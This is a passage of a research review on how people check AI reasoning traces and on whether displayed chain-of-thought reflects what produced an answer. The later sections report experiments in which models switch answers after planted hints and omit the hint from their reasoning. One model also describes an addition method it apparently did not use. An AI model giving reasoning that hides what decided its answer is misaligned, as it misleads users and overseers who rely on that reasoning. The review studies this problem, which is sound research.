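For each of the three columns, the researchers report the same result for the overall test of whether the four formats differ (H = 13.12, p = 0.004). Three different measurements would almost never match to two decimal places, so at least two of these figures are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of formats have their own values and don't depend on the overall test. None of them shows a significant difference in time, so the experiment doesn't establish that the interactive formats were faster. Accuracy also didn't differ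 significantly among the three interactive formats, so the graph may not be the best of them.

It's also unclear which feature helped. Compared with plain text, all three interactive formats added colours, a second panel and a list of facts, as well as a new layout. The list of facts could explain part of the gain, because it gives people something to compare each step with.

The researchers chose students who could easily solve the problems because they wanted to study checking rather than problem-solving. That is a reasonable choice, but it means the students were never in the position of the aquarium family, who asked because they didn't know. The students also knew their task was to find errors. The result shows that a better layout helps people who are already looking for mistakes in a subject they understand, but not that anyone would look unprompted.

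### Highlights that reassure

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler change on mistakes that models had made by themselves. With HoT, short for highlighted chain of thought, the model repeats the question with tags around its key facts, then puts matching tags around the places in its answer that use them. Software turns the tags into colours. The method raised the models' accuracy by two to three percentage points on most kinds of task.

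In the user study, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw highlights and the other saw the same text without them.

| | Plain text | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Seconds per answer | 62 | 47 |

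The highlights cut the time taken by a quarter, but overreliance rose from about 28% of wrong answers to 45%. Students varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights should still improve people's accuracy over a whole set of questions. By their figures, that holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model answered 95 of 100 questions correctly, people would make about 83 correct decisions with highlights and 78 without. But they would also accept 2.3 of the five wrong answers instead of 1.4. Someone who reads the reasoning mainly to catch mistakes would be better off with plain text.

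The bathroom example suggests why this might happen. The highlights would mark "10", "20" and "6 inches" in the answer because those come from the question, but not "÷ 10", because nothing in the question corresponds to it. The colours would correctly show that the model had used the right facts, and a hurried reader could take that as a sign that the answer was right, even though the mistake was in the unhighlighted part.

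The formats in the tile study took their colours partly from this work, but people caught more errors with them. The students in the tile study had no time limit, the errors were planted, and nine in ten of the solutions they saw were wrong. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

### Arguments and pictures

A graph can also show an argument. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 turn the case for an answer into a map in which premises lead to intermediate conclusions and then to a final one. The colour and style of each line show whether a statement supports or opposes the next. Each box in the map holds only a few words, such as "5am-6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty". Users can hover over a box to read the full sentence and open or close whole branches.

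The baseline was a text version of the same content, formatted with headings and bullet points. This is a fairer comparison than a solid paragraph because most chatbots already format their answers this way.

The 204 participants each saw one format and worked on one kind of puzzle. Some had word puzzles, such as using a list of timed activities to work out when a person could have gone to the park. Others had visual puzzles, in which they had to find the picture that completes a pattern. For each of 15 puzzles, participants gave an answer, read the AI's argument and then gave a final answer. In five puzzles, the AI's argument supported a wrong answer.

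| Effect of the graph compared with text | Word puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong AI answer | −14.4 points | No significant change |
| Replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Rejected a right AI answer | No significant change | +18.6 points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |

On hard word puzzles, people followed the AI's wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they had the graph. The graph made no difference on easy puzzles, presumably because people could solve them without it.

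The graph did harm on both easy and hard visual puzzles, mainly by making people reject right answers. It seems to have confused them more than it persuaded them. Wang and colleagues think this is because the graph describes pictures in words. To check a box, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes and positions while remembering the rest of the pattern. Participants asked for marks on the pictures themselves, which neither format offered.

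People who used the graph were less satisfied than people who used the other format on the kind of puzzle where the graph helped, and more satisfied on the kind where it hurt. Each participant rated only the format they had used, so nobody compared the two directly. Still, a company that chose a format by satisfaction scores would have chosen the worse one for both kinds of puzzle.

On word puzzles, the drop in following wrong answers was larger among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, but the graph also made them more inclined to reject right ones. An argument map may mostly help people who would read it carefully.

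The benefits may also be smaller outside the laboratory, because mistakes that a model makes on its own could be much less obvious than the ones tested. To produce wrong arguments, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and told the model to defend it. In a sample of 60 of the resulting graphs, 26 contained false or invented evidence and 30 drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence.

### When the trace runs to hundreds of steps

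The bathroom problem takes five steps, but real traces can be much longer. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that wrote an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on mathematics questions. One participant in the design study for Graphionale wanted no more than three or four layers with three to five boxes in each, or at most 20 boxes in total. A long trace therefore needs some grouping before anyone can use a diagram of it.

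ReTrace groups the lines of a reasoning trace by what the model is doing. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts them into four phases: defining the problem, working out a first solution, rechecking it and giving the final answer. It also divides each phase into smaller parts, such as "try alternative", and summarizes each one. Users see either four large blocks or a timeline and can click through the summaries to the original text.

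Eighteen people used the blocks, the timeline and the raw text, with a different question for each format. They understood the model's strategy better with the new layouts. Two researchers who didn't know which format each person had used scored the participants' descriptions of that strategy from 0 to 2. The median score was 1.5 with either layout and 1 with the raw text. Participants' estimates of how much of the trace was rechecking were typically off by 15 percentage points with the raw text. That error fell to less than one point with the new layouts, but only because the display stated the figure. Participants found the blocks less demanding than the raw text, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the new layouts.

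Neither the blocks nor the timeline made participants better at judging the answer. Seventeen of 18 judged it correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline, and the time they took didn't differ significantly. The questions were too easy to show an improvement. One question was how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Most adults can work that out without reading the model's reasoning.

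A harder question might not have changed the result, because a summary of strategy can be accurate and still hide an error. "Converted both sides to feet and multiplied them" is a fair summary of the faulty bathroom solution, but it leaves out the wrong number. The reader has to open the original step to see that number and has no particular reason to. Conklin and North raise the related problem that automatic grouping can hide a contradiction by replacing several conflicting statements with one fluent sentence.

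### Marking the suspicious steps

ReasonDiag, a system by Chen and colleagues, shows users where to look for errors in a reasoning trace. It splits the trace into sentences and uses a language model to pick out the checkable claims and the earlier sentences each claim depends on. It then checks facts by searching the web for evidence. To check logic, it translates a step and its premises into formulas and uses a program called a solver to test whether the step follows from the premises. As a precaution, the system marks a step as an error if the evidence is missing or contradictory.

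The display puts the steps along a line, colours suspected errors red and draws arcs from each one to the later steps that depend on it. A step that seems right in itself but depends on an earlier error gets a red outline. In the bathroom example, "120 ÷ 10 = 12 feet" should be red. The last step, "5 × 12 = 60", should have only the outline, because the multiplication is correct but the 12 is wrong. A user could start at the answer, notice the outline and trace it back to the error.

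A mathematics student worked back through a 97-step trace from the outlined final answer to a subtraction where the model had written that it would borrow from the thousands but never reduced the thousands digit. Another participant looked at a question about a baseball player's statistics for 1977. The model had first given some figures with the words "but I'm not sure", and later used them as facts without checking them, so someone who read only the final answer would not see the earlier caveat.

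ReasonDiag's weakness is false alarms. On 13 hand-marked traces, it found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong. GPT-5, when asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its marks were correct. At these average rates, in a trace with ten wrong steps, ReasonDiag would make about 8 correct marks and 18 false ones, while GPT-5 would make about 7 correct marks and 9 false ones.

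Chen and colleagues accept more false alarms because a missed error could send the user back to searching the whole trace, while a false alarm takes only a short check. That tradeoff suits someone determined to find the mistake. A less patient user may stop believing the marks, especially when the system performs poorly. In one trace with 154 checkable statements, it caught every error but was right about only 5% of the steps it marked. Many of the false alarms have a common source, since wrongly marking one early step can lead the system to mark everything that depends on it. Users who trace the arcs back to that step can dismiss the related false alarms together.

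Even a correctly marked mistake doesn't mean the answer is wrong. Models often make a mistake and fix it a few lines later, and the system aims to mark those mistakes too. Users who reject answers with a lot of red could therefore reject good ones.

The user study doesn't show whether any of this happens. Sixteen people tried the system on two traces and rated it highly, averaging 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. But the study didn't compare the system with plain text, and the results don't include how many people found the right errors. Some participants had trouble when one step linked to many others, and one said it became "impossible to tell which node connects to which".

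### Letting users edit the reasoning

Some mistakes are assumptions that only the user can correct. The aquarium agent usually assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which the family could have corrected but a web search or logic solver could not.

Pang and colleagues built Hippo for questions of this kind. It uses GPT-4o to organise DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into a tree of topics and subtopics, which grows on the screen one box at a time. GPT-4o also looks for places where the reasoning relies on a guess about the user, such as their holiday budget. The tree stops growing there, and the system displays a question that users can answer or skip. Users can also add, delete or rewrite any box. The model then writes its final answer from the edited reasoning.

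Sixteen people used Hippo for one personal dilemma and ordinary reasoning text for another. The dilemmas were whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who don't want help, and whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of one's hospitality. Participants could also edit the ordinary text, so the comparison tests the tree and its questions rather than the ability to edit.

| Average rating out of 7 | Editable text | Hippo |
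|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in caution was not. Seven people were more cautious with Hippo, seven were less cautious and two were the same. One of the less cautious people had worked on the reasoning and so trusted the answer "to align with my feedback". That is a reasonable basis for trusting advice meant to fit the user's situation, but a poor one for trusting a fact or a calculation, because a model can follow every instruction and still make a mistake the user never noticed.

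The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study could not measure whether people caught errors. It does show that the system's questions mattered more than the editing tools, since people rarely changed the tree unless the system asked them something. With ordinary text, only four of the 16 participants typed anything about their own experience or opinions. One participant knew they could edit the text but said, "I don't know where to start."

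An agent can also ask too many questions. Early users of the prototype lost patience when it stopped at every box, and others were frustrated when it asked nearly the same thing twice, so the researchers filtered out similar questions. Even then, one participant took the frequent requests for confirmation as a sign that the model wasn't very good. For the aquarium family, one question about where they live would probably be worth the interruption, because it would correct the assumption before the agent used it, and nobody would have to find it later in the log.

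## What reading the model's reasoning does to people's judgement

Most people read a model's reasoning while answering a question of their own, not to edit it or find a wrong step. Fernandes and colleagues ran an experiment with 559 people to measure how reading the reasoning affects those answers, and registered their predictions in advance. Each participant worked through ten logic problems in the style of the Law School Admission Test. They had to consult a chatbot beside each problem but gave their own answers.

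One group saw only the chatbot's answer. Another saw the answer and a short summary of the chatbot's reasoning. The last group saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. The chatbot was right on five of the ten problems, so a participant who always copied it would have scored five.

| Average | Answer only | Summary with answer | Full trace before answer |
|---|---|---|---|
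| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Task load (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

Summaries of the model's reasoning made no significant difference to people's scores, and full traces lowered scores by about 0.7 of a problem. The researchers had predicted that both would improve scores. Both made people trust the AI more and find it more interesting, exciting and novel. Task load barely differed, although the researchers had expected full traces to be the most demanding.

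People who saw full traces also overestimated their scores the most. All three groups guessed that they had solved about eight problems, but the full-trace group had solved fewer than the other two.

Participants also rated their confidence after each problem. The researchers scored these ratings with the Brier score, which is

average of (confidence − result)²

where confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% confident scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. Someone who leaves the slider at 50% every time scores 0.25. The groups averaged 0.289 with the answer only, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces, so on average all three would have done better by leaving the slider in the middle.

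People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how thoroughly they check.

### What the full-trace result can show

How participants used the chatbot may explain the lower scores. By their own descriptions, about 35% of the full-trace group mainly took answers from it, versus 28% of the summary group. About 21% of the full-trace group worked out their own answer and then compared it with the AI's reasoning, versus 29% of the summary group. One full-trace participant found the text so confusing that they asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

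More copying would move scores towards 5, which is consistent with the results. But Fernandes and colleagues report total scores rather than how often people followed the model's right and wrong answers, so the lower scores could come from overreliance, underreliance or both.

The comparison is also confounded because the groups used different models. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries, but it doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model. The researchers chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, which one model may have answered better.

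Only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers argue that this step should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the drop in scores more striking. The button could also have led some people to move on without seeing the answer. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button.

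No group had the reasoning in an optional drop-down, which is how ChatGPT usually presents it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of being shown the reasoning, not of choosing to open it. Both groups with reasoning also had to rate its usefulness after every problem, which probably made them pay more attention to it than they would in ordinary use.

### Problems too hard to solve alone

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did record people's judgements of right and wrong answers separately. In the study, 125 high school graduates judged AI answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

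| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people full reasoning traces raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and didn't change their acceptance of wrong ones. That is an improvement, though people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The conclusion fits the results for the one-sided argument somewhat better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by about four points.

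The researchers favour showing arguments on both sides, the condition in which people accepted wrong answers least often. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on the AI, largely when its prediction was wrong, and that people's overall accuracy didn't change.

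The full traces may have done better in Palod and colleagues' study than in Fernandes and colleagues' because they displaced less of the participants' own reasoning. People who can't solve a problem have little reasoning of their own to displace. When participants said they couldn't solve the problem, their judgements were 47% accurate with the answer alone and 59% accurate with the full trace. When they said they knew the answer, accuracy was 80% with the answer alone and 64% with the full trace. Few judgements were of this second kind, so the reversal is only suggestive.

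### Flaws that readers miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

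| Reasoning | Reported an error | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

(A "right" verdict is one that matches the label in the collection of scenarios, which reflects what its annotators agreed on.)

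About 60% of participants overlooked a missing step. Readers can notice a missing step only if they know it should be there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Missing steps were also the hardest flaw for six AI models to detect, and they were more common in the models' own reasoning than contradictions or invented details. Some omissions may be harmless because the step is obvious. Others resemble the aquarium agent's assumption about where the family lives. If the agent never states that assumption, its reasoning contains no false sentence for the family to catch.

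People reported many more errors when the verdict was wrong, and they did so even when the reasoning was sound. Disagreeing with the verdict made them more likely to call the reasoning flawed, but hardly better at telling whether it was. Error reports were 51 points higher for contradictory reasoning than for sound reasoning when the verdict was right, and 55 points higher when it was wrong.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" or confident words such as "clear" and "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

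These three percentages seem to cover sound reasoning as well as flawed reasoning, because their average is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the average for the flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore have also prevented some false alarms. But its effect was strongest for missing steps, so it probably made people miss real flaws.

Participants who missed a planted flaw trusted the system almost as much as those who read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who reported the flaw gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Some of that gap must come from the verdicts, since people who reported errors had more often seen a wrong verdict. The study asked all participants directly about errors, so people reading for their own purposes would probably notice fewer.

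### Reasoning written for machines

A model's reasoning can also be hard to read because it isn't written for readers. Developers use reasoning traces to train other models, and the traces that work best for this may be poor explanations. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, using questions about which events overlapped in time. They compared four kinds of trace: raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of that reasoning, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and correct reasoning that a program built from the relevant facts.

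The researchers trained four small models on each kind of trace. Raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while the program's correct reasoning was among the least useful. The researchers then asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, to rate five examples.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Program's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
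| "I understood the reasoning" | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.46, so they are probably averages.)

The most revealing result is that people saw fewer gaps in the summaries than in the raw traces, even though the researchers had asked for summaries of under 100 words, which must leave out much of a long trace. The ratings may be partly fair, because a raw trace can go off topic and skip steps. But a smooth summary could hide an omission that would be visible in the original.

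The difference in mental demand seems to conflict with Fernandes and colleagues' result, where full traces added no significant load. One explanation is that law-school logic is demanding with or without a trace, since all three groups in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment rated mental demand above 70 out of 100. Bhambri and colleagues' participants only had to rate the reasoning, so most of their effort went into reading it. They didn't have to decide whether an answer was right, so the study can't show which kind of trace would have helped them do that.

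### Mistaking easy reading for understanding

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information *processing fluency*. The proposed explanation for many of these results is that people mistake this ease for understanding. They follow each sentence easily and conclude that they have grasped the problem, or that the argument is sound.

A related effect is the *illusion of explanatory depth*. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. Reading an explanation doesn't require them to explain anything, so someone can read that 120 inches divided by 10 is 12 feet, find the sentence clear, and not notice that the divisor is wrong.

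Researchers can measure the illusion by asking people to predict a model's behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since participants always saw the explanations second.

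Something similar happens when people use AI to learn. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared several ways of studying with a language model in an experiment with 85 people. People felt they understood the material well after using an ordinary chat assistant, but they learned the least with it.

These findings show that how well people feel they are doing can differ from how well they do, but not that fluency causes the difference. Fernandes and colleagues tried to test the cause with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of one thing's effect passes through another. They asked whether reasoning traces led people to overestimate their performance by raising trust or by raising appeal. When the analysis included both, only appeal predicted larger overestimates. They see this as support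 for the fluency account, in which people enjoy a smooth exchange and take it as a sign that they are doing well.

The analysis provides weak support. It attributes only about a fifth of the full traces' estimated effect on overestimation to appeal, and summaries had no significant effect on overestimation. The appeal questions measured interest and excitement rather than ease of reading, and participants answered them after finishing all ten problems, so people who thought they had done well may have liked the chatbot for that reason. The traces also raised appeal by more than half a point without noticeably changing how many problems people thought they had solved.

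If readers find raw traces confusing, as Bhambri and colleagues' ratings suggest, fluency can't easily explain why they would trust them, but length might. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People may treat a long text as a sign of careful work even when they don't follow it. Fluency seems a better explanation for the effects of summaries and one-sided arguments.

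Palod and colleagues' data fit either account. When participants said a full trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

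### Why structured displays did better

The interactive formats in the previous section helped students find the wrong step in a solution. That result is compatible with the findings here because the studies made different comparisons. The students all saw the reasoning in some layout, while Fernandes and colleagues compared people who saw reasoning with people who saw none. A graph can therefore be easier to check than a paragraph and still leave people no better off than if they had seen only the answer.

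The participants were also reading for different purposes. The students had to judge the solution and name the faulty step, so they couldn't finish the task without examining the reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues' participants had to solve a problem, and they could avoid working it out themselves by accepting the AI's reasoning.

Telling people to look for errors isn't always enough. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment were told to do so and still overlooked missing steps. The instruction may not always be necessary either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, nobody had to list errors, yet the argument graph reduced overreliance on the AI in word puzzles. Participants had already given their own answer, so they had something to compare the AI's argument with.

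The kind of structure matters too. In Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 people looked for planted errors in short pieces of reasoning, averaging about four steps. The researchers compared six formats, including these three:

| Format | Wrong step identified | False alarms on sound reasoning | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sequence of steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
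| Plan first, then the steps | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

The simplest of the three did best, whereas plain text did worst in the students' experiment. But the students' plain text was a paragraph, while Lim and colleagues' interface split all the reasoning into separate steps. Both results suggest that short, separate steps make errors easier to find, and that adding a plan to them may not help. The exact percentages are uncertain because each comes from fewer than 50 judgements. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could carry what they learned from one format to the next.

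The AI's error rate also differed, at nine in ten in the students' experiment and one in two in Fernandes and colleagues'. Both rates favour displays that make people suspicious, but many AI systems are right far more often on everyday questions. If the AI in Palod and colleagues' experiment had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged about 74 answers in 100 correctly with the full trace and 60 with the answer alone. The trace would look like a clear success, even though people who saw it would still accept just over half of the wrong answers.

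## Whether the displayed reasoning is what produced the answer

The displays in the previous sections help readers check whether a model's reasoning is sound. But a reader can find every step correct and still not know whether that reasoning produced the model's answer.

Suppose aquarium passes cost about as much as four days of tickets, and a parent writes, "We're leaning towards the passes. Should we get them?" The model recommends them because a fifth visit would be free, members get a discount in the café, and the family could leave early without wasting a ticket. The parent checks all three claims and finds them true. But if the parent had leaned towards daily tickets, the model might have recommended those, for the equally true reasons that the family may not manage four visits and would pay less up front. If so, the parent's remark decided the answer, though it appears in neither set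 of reasons.

An influence missing from the displayed reasoning is less likely to mislead a reader in a calculation than in a recommendation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. A reader who adds up the sides will catch the mistake without knowing where it came from. In a proof or a calculation, the answer follows from the steps, so a wrong answer means that at least one step or premise is false, and checking them is enough to catch the error. In a recommendation, the reasons on both sides can all be true, and the answer depends on which ones the model lists and how it weighs them.

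Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer matters to anyone who wants to predict the model's next answer. Barez and colleagues describe a study that traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used a kind of lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. The difference doesn't matter to a user who needs only the sum, but someone who took the description as evidence that the model could add much longer numbers would be relying on a method it may not have used.

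Unfaithful reasoning can also make a right answer look wrong. A model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16 cm, then use the correct 13 cm in the next step without noting the change. A careful reader would notice the error and might reject the final perimeter even though it is correct.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't see what produced an answer, so they plant a cause and look for it in the reasoning:

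1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200, the rate of mentioning it is 25%. This rate excludes the 800 unchanged answers, so it isn't the share of all answers with faithful reasoning.

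Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, the example questions in the prompt all had the right answer in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, even when it was wrong, and argued for their choice without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks.

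Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran similar tests on 12 open-weight (downloadable) models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of the answers given with a hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones.

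| Study | Model | Reasoning that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model | 7% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice with quite different rates, so the figures depend on the test as well as the model. They also depend on the method for deciding whether a trace "mentions" a hint. Young found that three methods of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

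How often the reasoning acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's tests, it acknowledged hints that appealed to someone's opinion 53.9% of the time, the second-lowest rate of the six kinds. These hints are the closest to the parent's remark about the passes. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint can make the model look better at solving puzzles than it is, even though it doesn't produce a wrong answer.

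Readers are unlikely to spot an unmentioned hint by themselves, because it is a kind of missing step, and most participants in Park and colleagues' experiment overlooked missing steps. Readers also can't treat length as a sign that the reasoning is complete. In Anthropic's study, the reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it.

A user can still run a rough version of the test. The parent could start a new chat and ask the same question without stating a preference, or with the opposite one. If the recommendation flips every time the parent tries this, the listed reasons probably didn't decide it. A single flip is weaker evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same question by chance.

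### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that a reasoning trace isn't enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it by other means. They require the trace to include all the important causes of the answer and describe correctly how they led to it, though it need not report every internal computation. They suspect that traces will often fall short because models compute many things in parallel, while a trace presents a single sequence of steps.

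One study used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers involving chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-4o judged that 21.7% of the papers had a method or safety argument that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because a short account has to leave things out but may still be accurate. They ran other tests on traces that had failed the hint test. In one, replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so the answer depended on the trace at least in those cases.

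Their most informative test separates the hint from the reasoning it led to. They gave the model the plain question, without the hint, together with reasoning that it had written when the hint was present. Then they measured

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, with reasoning written under the hint) − P(hinted answer, with ordinary reasoning)

where P is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to the plain question. For hints attributed to a professor, the effect was clearly above zero in all the smaller models they tested, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This is good evidence against the view that such reasoning is only decoration added after the model has settled on an answer. It is less reassuring for a reader, because it means the text can carry the hint's influence without revealing it.

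Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. With 16 traces, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model, though it stayed below 50% for two others. They take the increase as a sign that the traces are incomplete. But if each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

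1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user who sees one trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The researchers respond that if mentions were random, they should have become more common for every kind of hint, but mentions of two kinds barely changed. Random mentions would also produce this result if the chance of mentioning those two kinds were close to zero.

The language model that judged whether traces mentioned a hint often disagreed with human labels. The researchers therefore repeated two of the tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and got similar results.

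Some researchers defend traces on practical grounds. A doctor may be able to verify a diagnosis from a textbook argument even if the model reached it by matching similar cases. A model may also need to write out intermediate results to solve hard problems, which makes the text part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that traces can be useful in these ways, but warn that the doctor could miss a systematic error in how the model matches cases.

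Barez and colleagues defend faithfulness as a standard against the further objection that it is unfair because people rationalise their decisions too. They argue that in critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while people often use a model's reasoning without any such check. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

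The two sides disagree more about what to call the evidence than about the evidence itself. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues don't recommend discarding it. An accurate account that leaves out the decisive cause misleads someone considering a recommendation about as much as a false account would.

### Which steps did the work

A layered display may highlight the key steps of a long trace, which assumes that the important steps can be identified from the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this assumption on mathematics problems. They stopped a model after each step, had it finish the solution 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They measured a step's importance by how much that proportion changed when the step was added.

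One geometry solution contains two steps that both look like routine self-checking. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, but this made no difference. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This check uncovered a wrong sign, which raised the chance of the model reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

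Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps. The models did better than a simple baseline but far below the best result the data allowed. Special training helped mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. A display that relies on a model to choose the key steps could therefore direct readers to the wrong ones.

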